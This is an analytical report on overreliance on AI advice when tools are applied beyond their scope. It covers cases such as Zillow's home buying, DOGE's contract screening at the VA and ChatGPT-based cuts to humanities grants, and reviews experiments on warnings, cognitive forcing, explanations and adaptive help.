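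Halfway through, the researchers could weaken the drain from 5 to 4 without updating the sound adviser. After thirty years of good advice, the adviser would now be operating outside its scope. It would recommend an inflow of 5, and the tub would slowly fill. Some participants could also test each choice in a simulator first. If the simulator uses the current drain, they should reject the outdated advice sooner. If it still assumes a drain of 5, its results will support the adviser's recommendation, and participants may trust the wrong answer more than people without a simulator do.

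## Records of AI tools used in climate policy, government and business

Experiments show how people use advice in artificial settings. Researchers need records of real use to learn whether ministries and companies apply AI tools to problems outside the tools' scope, and what happens when they do. Climate policy has few such records. Many publications discuss what AI could or should do for governments, and readers can easily mistake these for evidence of how governments use it.

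### Five cases that involved a government

A 2024 review looked for governments that had used AI on sustainability problems, which it took to include policing and housing as well as the environment. The reviewers searched Google Scholar in October 2022, found few real cases, and then followed citations to and from papers that seemed relevant. They also read national AI strategies, a European Commission database of public-sector projects, and consultancy reports. The academic search produced five articles about tools that researchers had developed or used with a government.

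Only one of the five tools concerned the natural environment. Bolton, Raven and Mintrom described a pilot project at Port Phillip Bay in Melbourne that used a Bayesian network, a model that represents causes and effects as linked probabilities. The network helped participants work through a complicated decision more clearly, but they could not confirm that it changed any policy. The other tools helped Slovenian municipalities coordinate investments, New York City find landlords who might be abusing tenants, US police departments predict which officers might use excessive force, and Wisconsin courts score offenders by risk. The New York tool saved the city resources. In Slovenia, Benčina reported promising results in 2007, but four years later one case study in a further trial remained unfinished and nobody else would take part.

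Vinuesa and others estimated in 2020 that, of the 169 targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, AI could help the world reach 134 and could make 59 harder to reach. More than 60 countries had published AI strategies. In the strategies the reviewers read, governments promised higher productivity and a better environment but seldom described a tool in use. Entries in the Commission's database rarely showed whether a tool worked or was still running, and many of the database's links were dead.

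Governments may have used AI without publishing anything about it, so the count of five articles does not measure how much they used it. The search also took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any official had a general-purpose chatbot.

### What later reviews add

*AI and climate resilience governance* (Mehryar, Yazdanpanah and Tong, 2024), a review led from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, covers 244 studies that applied AI to climate adaptation or disasters. Of these, 64% only assessed risks, for example by mapping where floods are likely. Another 29% evaluated policies, and 6% supported putting them into practice. These are shares of published research, so they show what researchers analysed, not what governments decided.

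Many of the studies that evaluated policies reused methods and tools from earlier risk assessments. This shifts a tool from forecasting to judging actions, which can take it outside its scope. Reuse can be reasonable, since some of the studies added social and economic data or simulated how people would respond. But Mehryar and colleagues warn that decision-support tools tend to identify the best measures for today's exposure and vulnerability, even though both will change, partly because of the measures themselves.

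The broadest recent survey is Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*. They gathered 8,504 papers from 2020 to 2024 on AI in sustainability research, and deliberately left out advice on how governments or companies should apply AI. According to their chapter on floods, conflicts, epidemics and other shocks that strike together, AI is "rarely used openly" in decisions about these shocks because officials decide under pressure, with unreliable information and hard moral choices, and find it difficult to trust an AI system in those conditions.

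That is a judgement by experts, who did not count decisions, and the word "openly" means that officials may have used AI without mentioning it. If the judgement is right, the usual problem in such crises has been too little use of AI, and overtrust would be rare because use is rare. Google DeepMind paid for part of the work and employs two of the authors. A funder that sells AI has more reason to want its use overstated than understated, so this finding is easier to believe.

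Galaz and colleagues call it "transfer context bias" when people apply a system to a setting it was not designed for, such as a small farm when the data came from large industrial ones. Their literature count suggests where this could happen. The United States appears 2,548 times in the papers, as a place studied or as the home of a leading author, and China 2,286 times. The Maldives appears twice, and Niger and Tuvalu do not appear at all. A ministry in Niger that wanted an AI tool for its farmers would probably have to use one developed elsewhere. The count cannot show whether such ministries do this or whether they test the tools first.

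Some of the reported benefits rest on users' confidence, which is a poor measure of whether a planning tool has helped. Galaz and colleagues describe an urban planning framework whose users felt more confident in AI-assisted decisions because they could see the scenarios clearly. In the film-question experiments, people also became more confident when they had access to an AI that was nearly always wrong.

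### Expectation about the IPCC and about ministries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has an obvious use for AI. Its last assessment took more than 700 authors several years and runs to about 8,000 pages. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) sets out the IPCC's choices about whether to use AI to find papers, help assess them, and explain the finished reports. All member governments would have to agree to any comprehensive policy on AI use.

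Buck and colleagues describe four scenarios that differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does. In the scenario most relevant to overtrust, people come to see AI summaries as more complete and less political than the work of human experts. Groups with an agenda then produce rival assessments from the same papers, and readers choose whichever suits them. The scenarios are meant as thought experiments, not predictions, so they are not evidence that any of this is happening.

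People already use chatbots to interpret IPCC text, and Buck and colleagues worry that this could weaken the panel's careful wording about uncertainty. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. If a chatbot turns "the sea will likely rise by half a metre" into "the sea will rise by half a metre", the reader is no longer warned that the statement could have up to a one in three chance of being wrong. Chatbots can also keep the wording intact, and Buck and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

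Much other writing on AI for policymakers is even further from a record of actual use. In *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy*, Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the climate pledges that countries submit under the Paris Agreement. They wanted to help governments prepare the next round of pledges, but they ran the test themselves. The climate training for one model, ClimateBERT, used company reports and research abstracts, so even this test applied the model to a new kind of text. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, discusses how biases might affect officials who work with AI and illustrates this with hypothetical decisions about parks and traffic.

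The best public records concern short forecasts, such as those of the US National Hurricane Center. Its parent agency also runs a machine-learning system that forecasts harmful algal blooms in places such as Lake Erie, which Galaz and colleagues say helps public health warnings and fisheries. Forecasters can soon check whether a predicted bloom appeared. None of these reviews offers a comparable record for a chatbot that advises a climate ministry, though some officials are very probably using chatbots, given how common they now are.

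Evidence about what happens when an organisation uses a tool beyond its scope has to come from other fields. Three American cases have enough public documentation to examine.

### Zillow buys houses

Zillow, a property website, publishes the "Zestimate", a machine-learning estimate of a home's value. It also ran Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, made minor repairs and resold them. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the Zestimate was one of the first steps in Zillow's decision whether to buy a home.

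An estimate of a house's current value can be good enough for a curious owner, but a company that will hold the house for months needs to know what it will sell for at the end. The market changed quickly in 2021. Zillow seems to have bought most of its homes in the $250,000 to $500,000 range. Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021) show that year-over-year growth in the number of homes sold in that range fell from 48% in May to about 3% by the autumn.

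Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. It lost about $304 million on its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get for them. In November it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. The loss for the whole year was $881 million, according to GeekWire. In the last quarter of the year, homes sold for more than Zillow had expected, and it wrote down $160 million less than the midpoint of its estimate.

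Buying at an estimated price can lose money even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a company values many homes, each worth $300,000. A third of its estimates are $15,000 too low, a third are exact and a third are $15,000 too high. It offers each owner the estimated price, and owners sell only if the offer is at least what the home is worth.

| Offer | Does the owner sell? | Company overpays by |
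|---|---|---|
| $285,000 | No | (no purchase) |
| $300,000 | Yes | $0 |
| $315,000 | Yes | $15,000 |

The estimates' errors average zero, but the company overpays by an average of $7,500 on the homes it buys. Testing the estimates against ordinary sales would not reveal this overpayment, because it comes from using the estimates as offers. Real owners know less about their homes' value than the owners in this example do, and some will accept less for a quick sale. Zillow's public statements don't show how much of its loss arose this way.

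Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Taken at face value, this means the company's leaders overtrusted their forecasts for this task. But his statement is limited evidence. Fortune notes that Zillow had earlier blamed a shortage of labour and builders to fix up the homes. A chief executive would also find it more comfortable to blame forecasting than a decision to expand too fast, which would have made any error more expensive.

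The case is weaker evidence of automation bias among Zillow's staff. Showing that bias would require records of employees who saw good reason to think a particular estimate was too high but still bought the home at that price.

### Choosing contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel

In early 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, part of the work fell to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and interviewed him. He had no experience in government or health care, and finished the first version of the code on his second day.

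The tool used general-purpose language models from OpenAI. It sent a model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and prompted it to extract details such as the price. It then prompted the model to classify the contract as "munchable" or not, meaning whether the department could cancel it. The instructions exempted direct patient care but did not explain which other services hospitals depend on or which ones the law requires.

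The results contained obvious errors. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked internet services as "munchable" because they were several steps removed from patients. In one case it extracted no details from a contract and still recommended cancelling it. ProPublica found that this contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

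The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research, but did not establish that the tool was the reason for the cancellations. Lavingia said he passed on a list and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". A spokesman for the department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

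Two dozen cancellations prove little about whether the tool influenced the department's decisions. The department said it had 76,000 contracts and had cancelled nearly 600, or about 0.8%. By a rough calculation, about 16 of the 2,000 marked contracts would have been cancelled even if the tool had no influence. The known figure is at least 24, which is not far above 16. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts and found that the department's own lists had left out dozens and contained significant errors. With a complete list, anyone could check whether the department cancelled marked contracts more often than similar unmarked ones.

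In this case, a badly designed tool was used for a task for which nobody had shown it to be adequate. The case does not show that Lavingia, who built the tool, overtrusted it. He told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says". It is not known whether the reviewers overtrusted it. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, and one recalled having a few hours to respond. If the same conditions applied to his list, reviewers would have struggled to correct it even if they distrusted it.

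Newer models would avoid some of the faults. A leading model in late 2026 can read a whole contract and would be much less likely to get the price wrong. Someone would still have to specify which services the department considered essential, and the people who wrote the instructions had not worked that out.

### A chatbot and the humanities grants

In March 2025 two DOGE employees arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture, to cancel grants that conflicted with the president's agenda. *DOGE’s AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts* (Schuessler, 2026) describes how they gave ChatGPT short project summaries from the internet. They asked it whether each project related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No".

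ChatGPT can sort short texts by subject, so this task looks better suited to it than judging hospital contracts. But the Miami Herald reported that one of the employees testified he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. A "Yes" could mean that a project was about discrimination or that its summary mentioned a minority in passing. Even a correct answer would not have settled whether the agency should end the grant.

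The agency ended more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal judge found the cancellations unconstitutional and ruled that DOGE had no authority to make them, according to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026).

The evidence points mainly to a management decision, and people who had set out to cancel grants could use ChatGPT's answers without trusting them much. The spreadsheet of those answers covered 1,162 grants, according to a list of court exhibits published by the ACLS (the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued). It must therefore have left out more than 200 of the cancelled grants. One of the employees had also made a list of keywords, such as "indigenous" and "equality", to find grants to cut. Citing sworn testimony, the ACLS adds that the agency ended some grants even though its own staff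 had found no conflict with the new policies.

The government argued in court that if grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. The judge replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", the Free Speech Center reports. Officials and executives can escape some blame by saying afterwards that they relied on a tool, so such statements are weak evidence of how much they trusted it when they made the decision.

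### Why organisations carry a tool to a new problem

People tend to expect an AI that has done one task well to manage related ones. Commentators often give four other reasons why organisations use a tool beyond its scope, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others: the tool is already paid for, its results look precise, leaders and vendors press for adoption, and projects start from the technology instead of the problem.

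Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model at the VA because the department had already signed up for it, although newer ones could process more than 50 times as much text. The existing contract explains his choice of model, but not why the department used a language model for the job at all. A planning office might likewise reuse its flood model because a new one would require money, data and staff. The reuse that Mehryar and colleagues found in research is consistent with this explanation, but their review doesn't record anyone's motives, so the explanation is still a conjecture for climate policy.

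Research on courts gives some support to the idea that precise results appeal to decision-makers. Hartmann and Wenzelburger found that legal professionals in Wisconsin deferred to risk scores because a score seemed to supply evidence for an uncertain and risky decision. They may have believed the scores, which would be overtrust. They may instead have wanted something to point to if a released offender committed another crime, which would not be overtrust, as with the Canadian judges who used software they thought little of. A single figure for flood damage in 2060 could appeal to a minister for both reasons, but nobody seems to have studied whether it does.

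Pressure from leaders is clearly documented at the VA. Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days (his figure is higher than the department's), and that even with code it was "not really possible". The deadline made a shortcut almost certain. Pressure from vendors and consultants is harder to connect to any misuse. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells such work, has warned governments about getting stuck in "pilot purgatory", and national strategies often express a fear of falling behind other countries. These documents show that governments are under pressure to adopt AI, but not that the pressure led any agency to use a tool on the wrong problem.

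Starting from the problem is sensible advice, and it is one of the four lessons in the 2024 review of sustainability policy. The review bases this lesson on the enthusiastic tone of strategies and reports, without a documented case of a ministry that had a tool first and then looked for a use. At the VA and the humanities agency, officials had a task and a deadline before someone turned to a language model. Zillow is a better candidate for a case where the tool came first, since it had published price estimates for years before it began to buy homes. It hasn't said publicly whether having the estimates led it into the business.

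A fifth reason, lack of expertise, may matter as much as these. In 2022 Mehryar and colleagues surveyed 40 people who work on AI, climate or disasters. The obstacle to wider use of AI that they named most often was organisations' lack of expertise in both AI and climate science. The same shortage could also lead to misuse, because an office without that expertise can't easily tell whether a tool suits a new problem. Only two of the 40 worked in government, so the survey provides little evidence about ministries in particular.

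### How common the problem is

These cases don't show how often tools fail outside their scope, because they became public for reasons connected with the failure. Zillow had to report its losses to investors, someone gave ProPublica the VA's code, and a lawsuit made the humanities spreadsheet public. A planning office that gets a good result from trying its flood model on a new town has no reason to announce it.

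Suppose 1,000 organisations use a tool outside its scope and it goes badly for 50 of them. Journalists or courts expose half of the failures, while only one success in a hundred gets any attention.

| | Number | Become public |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 25 |
| Successes | 950 | about 10 |

A reader of the public record would see 35 cases, about 70% of them failures, although the true failure rate is 5%. The published successes are also biased, because developers choose which ones to report. Galaz and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's use of AI to cut the energy that cools Google's data centres as a notable success, in a report that DeepMind partly funded. It may well be a success, and this kind is easy to verify because engineers can read the electricity meter within hours.

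It can take years to learn whether a climate decision succeeded or failed. Zillow's mistake appeared in its accounts within months, but if a town builds a flood wall too low because of a bad estimate for 2060, the wall will seem adequate until water comes over it. The small number of public failures in climate policy so far could therefore mean that officials have been careful, that they seldom use AI for such decisions, or that the results are not yet known.

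## Trials of warnings, explanations and other help for the user

When an organisation uses a tool beyond its scope, the person reading the output may be the last one who can catch a mistake. Researchers have tried to help that person by changing what they see on the screen or learn beforehand. Paying people for accuracy helped a little in the film experiments, and presenting an AI as less human-like led people to judge it more sensibly in the sixty-round game. Other trials have used warnings, delays, explanations and advice that adapts to the user.

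### What a remedy has to achieve

A remedy that makes people reject more wrong advice can still make their decisions worse, because they may reject more right advice too. Suppose an AI is right in a share *p* of cases. Let *w* be the rise in the share of right answers when the advice is wrong, and *r* the rise in the share of right advice that people reject. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*.

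On yes-or-no questions, an intervention that makes people equally more likely to reject any advice, right or wrong, improves their accuracy only if the AI is wrong more often than it is right. For example, if the intervention raises the rejection rate by 10 percentage points and the AI is right 90% of the time, it corrects one answer in a hundred and makes nine wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time, it corrects four and makes six wrong.

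A remedy raises accuracy when *p* is below *w*/(*w* + *r*), so it works over a wider range of *p* if it helps people tell right advice from wrong. Judging a remedy therefore requires both *w* and *r*, but many trials report only one of them or a combined score.

### Marking the unusual cases

One remedy is to mark the cases that don't resemble the model's training data. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested this in *Warnings and Endorsements*, where participants received an AI's prediction and could adjust it. Some cases were similar to the training data ("inliers") and others were not ("outliers"). Ideally, participants would adjust the prediction more on outliers, where the AI is more likely to err.

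The wheat model from earlier shows how using one adjustment for every forecast can go wrong. At 20°C it forecasts 7.0 tonnes per hectare and the real yield is 7.2, so the best adjustment is +0.2. At 28°C it forecasts 11.0 and the real yield is again 7.2, so the best adjustment is −3.8. Someone who applies the average adjustment, −1.8, to both forecasts will miss by 2 tonnes per hectare each time. This makes the 20°C forecast worse and removes only about half of the error at 28°C.

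In the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers made adjustments that were too alike across the two kinds of case. They ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind.

In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning when a case was an outlier, an endorsement when it was an inlier, or both kinds of message. The warning cut the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%. If mixing outliers and inliers did as much harm here as in the first experiment, participants who saw both messages were still about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who see only one kind of case.

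A numerical prediction is seldom simply right or wrong, so these results don't divide into wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected. Correcting the prediction too little for an outlier resembles overreliance, and correcting it too much for an inlier resembles underreliance, but the published averages combine the two.

The third experiment added "fringeliers", cases with values just outside the range of the training data. These are a hard test for a message that is either on or off, because it can't show how far outside the range a case is. At 23°C, one degree beyond its data, the wheat model's forecast is only about half a tonne too high. A user who had learned to subtract 3.8 tonnes from every forecast with a warning would end up more than three tonnes too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that the warnings and endorsements still helped when such cases were included.

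### What the system has to know

A system can warn users that a case falls outside its training data only if it has a record of the range of that data. This is easy for a model with a fixed list of inputs, because the software can store the lowest and highest training value of each input and compare every new case with them. The check doesn't require outcomes, so it can flag a forecast for 2060 as easily as one for tomorrow.

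A check that tests each value separately can miss unusual combinations. A flood model's data may include heavy rain and frozen ground but never both together, so a case with both would pass the check despite being new. Engineers can compare whole cases instead, but they then have to decide how much difference to allow.

The check also misses concept shift. If developers paved the fields above the river town, the software would endorse a wrong forecast because the rainfall figures would still be within range. The same would happen with the fuel-tax model if the price rise was within its range but the tax was permanent. An endorsement is riskier than a warning because a mistaken endorsement encourages the user to stop looking for problems, while a mistaken warning wastes some time or leads to a needless correction.

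Chatbots are harder still, because there is no short list of minimum and maximum values to compare with a question typed in free text.

For planners who work on the distant future, nearly every case they look at would carry a warning. These warnings would be accurate, but they wouldn't help planners rank the cases, and a bare warning doesn't show which way the model errs or by how much.

### General warnings about AI errors

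If a system can't identify the risky cases, its makers can still remind people that it makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such reminders on an invented medical task. Participants classified 60 tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled each sample and always mislabelled one kind, which had a 60–40 split and made up a sixth of the total. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

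The first experiment compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. The other two experiments used a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The right-hand column covers the same kind of sample after the AI was turned off.

| Group | Wrong advice accepted | Same mistake without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (175 students)** | | |
| Told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
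| Told that 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2 (198 people online)** | | |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3 (243 people online)** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings caused almost no increase in how often people rejected correct advice, which stayed between about 1% and 2% in every group with the AI. But most of the samples were easy, so people had little reason to doubt the correct labels. On a harder task, the same message might lead people to reject more correct advice.

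The benefit is less certain than the table suggests. In the first experiment, only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the samples with AI advice. The gap between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance. The general warning worked well in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third, which used the same wording.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still protected people after the AI was turned off. They note that the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so these comparisons don't establish that the warning protected people. The second experiment is better evidence for a lasting benefit.

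In the third experiment, the tool's advice was right on five out of six samples, yet people who received its advice made about twice as many errors across all 60 samples as people who worked alone (roughly 6% versus 3%).

Participants were generally aware that the AI made errors. In the third experiment, more than four fifths of those with the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at around 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group with no information estimated the error rate most accurately but accepted the most wrong advice. Participants evidently knew roughly how often the AI failed without knowing where, even though all its errors were on one kind of sample.

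### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes users think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online workers. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's advice. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

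The workers looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, and picked a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. The comparison groups saw its advice and an explanation at once. In one design, they also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI. The figures are for choosing the ingredient to remove.

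| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted wrong advice | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people accepted a quarter less of the wrong advice, but their overall accuracy didn't change, probably because they also rejected more of the right advice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often they did so, but the rates in the paper give a rough estimate. A quarter of the cases had wrong advice, so if *c* is the share of right answers when the AI was right, then 0.56 = 0.75*c* + 0.25 × 0.08 for the ordinary designs, which makes *c* about 72%. The same calculation for forcing gives about 67%. People therefore rejected roughly 28% of the right advice in the ordinary designs and 33% with forcing, where some people may never have clicked to see the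 advice.

With *w* at 0.19 and *r* at 0.05, forcing raises accuracy whenever the AI is right in less than about 79% of cases. The AI in the experiment was right slightly less often than that. Forcing would lower accuracy by two or three percentage points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and raise it by seven points with one that is right half the time. If people behaved the same way on unfamiliar cases, forcing would reduce accuracy slightly within a tool's scope but improve it considerably outside. Even with that improvement, their accuracy would reach only 47%, about what they managed without any AI.

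People disliked the help and found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface based on users' preferences would tend to pick one with which users miss the AI's mistakes.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking went from 2% to 11% accuracy in identifying both the right ingredient and the right replacement. The rest went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient, so the inequality was mainly in choosing the replacement, the harder half of the task.

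*Engaging with AI* (2025), a later comparison of interface designs, reports that questions prompting users to examine the AI's reasoning encouraged more critical thought. This is a less direct test of forcing than a comparison of accepted and rejected advice would be. In the emissions-checking experiment, having to type in corrections made people accept more wrong figures. Extra work helps only if it comes before the user accepts the advice, or is the same whether they accept or reject it.

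### Explanations

Designers often add explanations in the hope that users will notice when the AI's reasoning is faulty. In the meal experiment, however, people who saw wrong advice with an explanation found the right ingredient 8% of the time, against 49% for people with no AI. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Vicente and Matute cite a review of many experiments, by Vaccaro and others, which found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

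*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations kept people from accepting wrong suggestions only when they made it easier or more worthwhile to check the advice than to trust it. For example, if an AI reports a company's emissions and highlights the cell it read, the user can check the figure in seconds. A list of the ten factors behind an estimate of flooding in 2060 adds to the user's reading without providing anything to check the estimate against.

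A 2026 experiment examined how explanations might do harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had moved the AI's estimate. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right on only half of the cars shown.

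On average, each participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong advice 1.0 times (a harmful change) and from a wrong answer to its right advice 0.6 times. People who rated the AI as more transparent made more changes of both kinds. The study's statistical model splits the link between perceived transparency and harmful changes into two parts. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes (+0.428). With those attitudes held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes (−0.255). The two parts add up to a modest overall link of +0.173.

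That is weaker than a finding that explanations cause overreliance. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they could not assign how transparent participants felt the AI was. Participants rated the AI after the task, so those who had followed it may have called it clear and competent to justify doing so. The explanations themselves had no clear effect on harmful changes. Their correlation with harmful changes was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful changes per person over the twelve cars, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues have shown a plausible route from explanation to overreliance, but explanations had only a small effect on perceived transparency, the first step in that route.

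More detail about the advice may change how much people follow it without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared several ways of breaking down advice based on more than one type of data. Participants' behavior differed between designs when the AI was right (p = 0.0008), but not detectably when it was wrong (p = 0.22). None of the more detailed interfaces helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

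Information about the case seems more useful than information about the tool. In *Engaging with AI*, showing people the AI's confidence in each answer led them to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Showing its past performance did not have this effect, and people kept following wrong advice. Confidence scores are only a partial solution for a tool used outside its scope, because a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer about cases unlike those it was built on, as the straight-line wheat model would at 28°C.

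### Showing people where the AI fails

Users in the tissue experiments knew the AI's error rate but not which cases it was most likely to get wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people this information in short descriptions of how well an AI does on particular groups of cases. A description for the flood model might read "forecasts are usually too low for towns below a dam". The study had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

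The descriptions could raise the accuracy of people and AI together by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. Few other remedies have been shown to do both. In the terms used above, *w* goes up while *r* goes down, so accuracy improves whatever the value of *p*.

Someone must find a tool's weak spots before they can be described, which requires test cases with known answers from every group that matters. Descriptions therefore suit a tool with known faults in a familiar field. They can't cover a group that nobody has tested, and a user might wrongly take the lack of a description as a sign that the tool works well for that group.

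The content of training matters as much as whether people receive any. Training in writing prompts did not help the consultants on the brand task, whereas Cabrera's participants learned when not to rely on the AI.

### Advice that adapts to the user

A single fixed message can't suit both users who trust the AI too much and users who trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured how trust correlates with overreliance and underreliance in cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Across its task settings, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.78 for overreliance and between −0.74 and −0.90 for underreliance. These figures pool all the users in a setting, which usually makes the correlation look stronger than it is for any one person. They still suggest that a system able to sense a user's trust should discourage reliance when trust is very high and encourage it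 when trust is very low.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who also ran the meal experiment, built a system that learns how to help each person, according to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). The system gives a full recommendation, gives part of an explanation or withholds the answer, depending on the user's skill, how much they like hard thinking and the AI's confidence. It learns by reinforcement, trying different kinds of help and repeating those that lead to good results.

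In two online experiments, 316 and 964 participants chose suitable exercise for fictitious patients. Those who used the version of the AI support trained for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The published summary does not give separate rates for right and wrong advice, so the gain could come from less overreliance, less underreliance or both.

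Simplifying advice can also compensate for the way people misread it. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) replaced an AI's exact score with a few broad categories and chose the boundaries to offset users' biases. Suppose a bank should approve any applicant with at least a 70% chance of repaying, but its staff are too pessimistic and subtract ten points from every score. They would reject an applicant with a score of 74%. If the screen instead shows the applicant's category, accurately labelled "above 70%, average 85%", they subtract ten points from the average, get 75% and approve. In a randomised trial with loan specialists, the simpler scores improved decisions, and the boundaries could differ from person to person.

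Both methods depend on records of good and bad outcomes. The Harvard system can learn which help worked only if it has data on which decisions were right, and the bank needs repayment records to set its categories. A category reading "average 85%" stops being true when the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Participants | Effect | Cost or condition | Tested outside the model's range? |
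|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking unusual and ordinary cases (*Warnings and Endorsements*) | People online | Distance from the best prediction fell by 49% with both messages | A record of the training data's range | Yes |
| General warnings (Vicente and Matute) | 175, 198 and 243 | Wrong advice accepted: 29% to 13%, 30% to 17%, 35% to 32%. Right advice rejected: little change | A line of text; the effect is unreliable | No, but the AI always failed on one kind of case |
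| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 | Wrong advice accepted: 64% to 48%. Right advice rejected: about 28% to 33% | Users like it less | No |
| Explanations (Matschak and colleagues) | 200 | No clear effect on harmful changes of mind | May raise trust | Partly, with inputs altered to mislead the AI |
| Descriptions of weak spots (Cabrera and colleagues) | 225 | Better on both right and wrong advice | Tests on each group of cases | Only on groups with known results |
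| Adaptive help (Harvard SEAS) | 316 and 964 | More accurate than fixed advice | Known outcomes to learn from | Not reported |
| Simpler scores (Dreyfuss and Hoong) | Loan specialists | Better decisions | Known outcomes; some detail lost | Not reported |

The sizes of the effects in the table can't be compared, because the tasks and measures differ. For example, one effect is a fall from 64% to 48% on photographs of meals, and another is a 49% fall in the distance from a best prediction. No trial here compared several of these remedies on cases both inside and outside a model's range.

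### From a fifteen-minute task to a ministry

Most of these experiments lasted about 15 minutes and used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Policy work differs in ways that should affect some remedies more than others.

Remedies that need known outcomes will transfer worst to long-range decisions. A ministry has no record of which past decisions about 2060 were right, so it can't train an adaptive system, set the boundaries of a simplified score or describe the groups of cases on which its model fails. It could do these things for short-range questions, such as next winter's heating demand, but would then risk applying the results to longer-range questions. Range warnings and cognitive forcing don't need outcomes, so they are the better candidates for long-range decisions.

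Forcing depends on the user's own first answer being reasonably accurate. On the questions the AI got wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient about half the time. An official who shares the MIT students' mistake about emissions, and has to commit to it first, may find it harder to accept correct advice. On such questions, having the official run a simple simulation before seeing the advice would make more sense than asking for an unaided guess.

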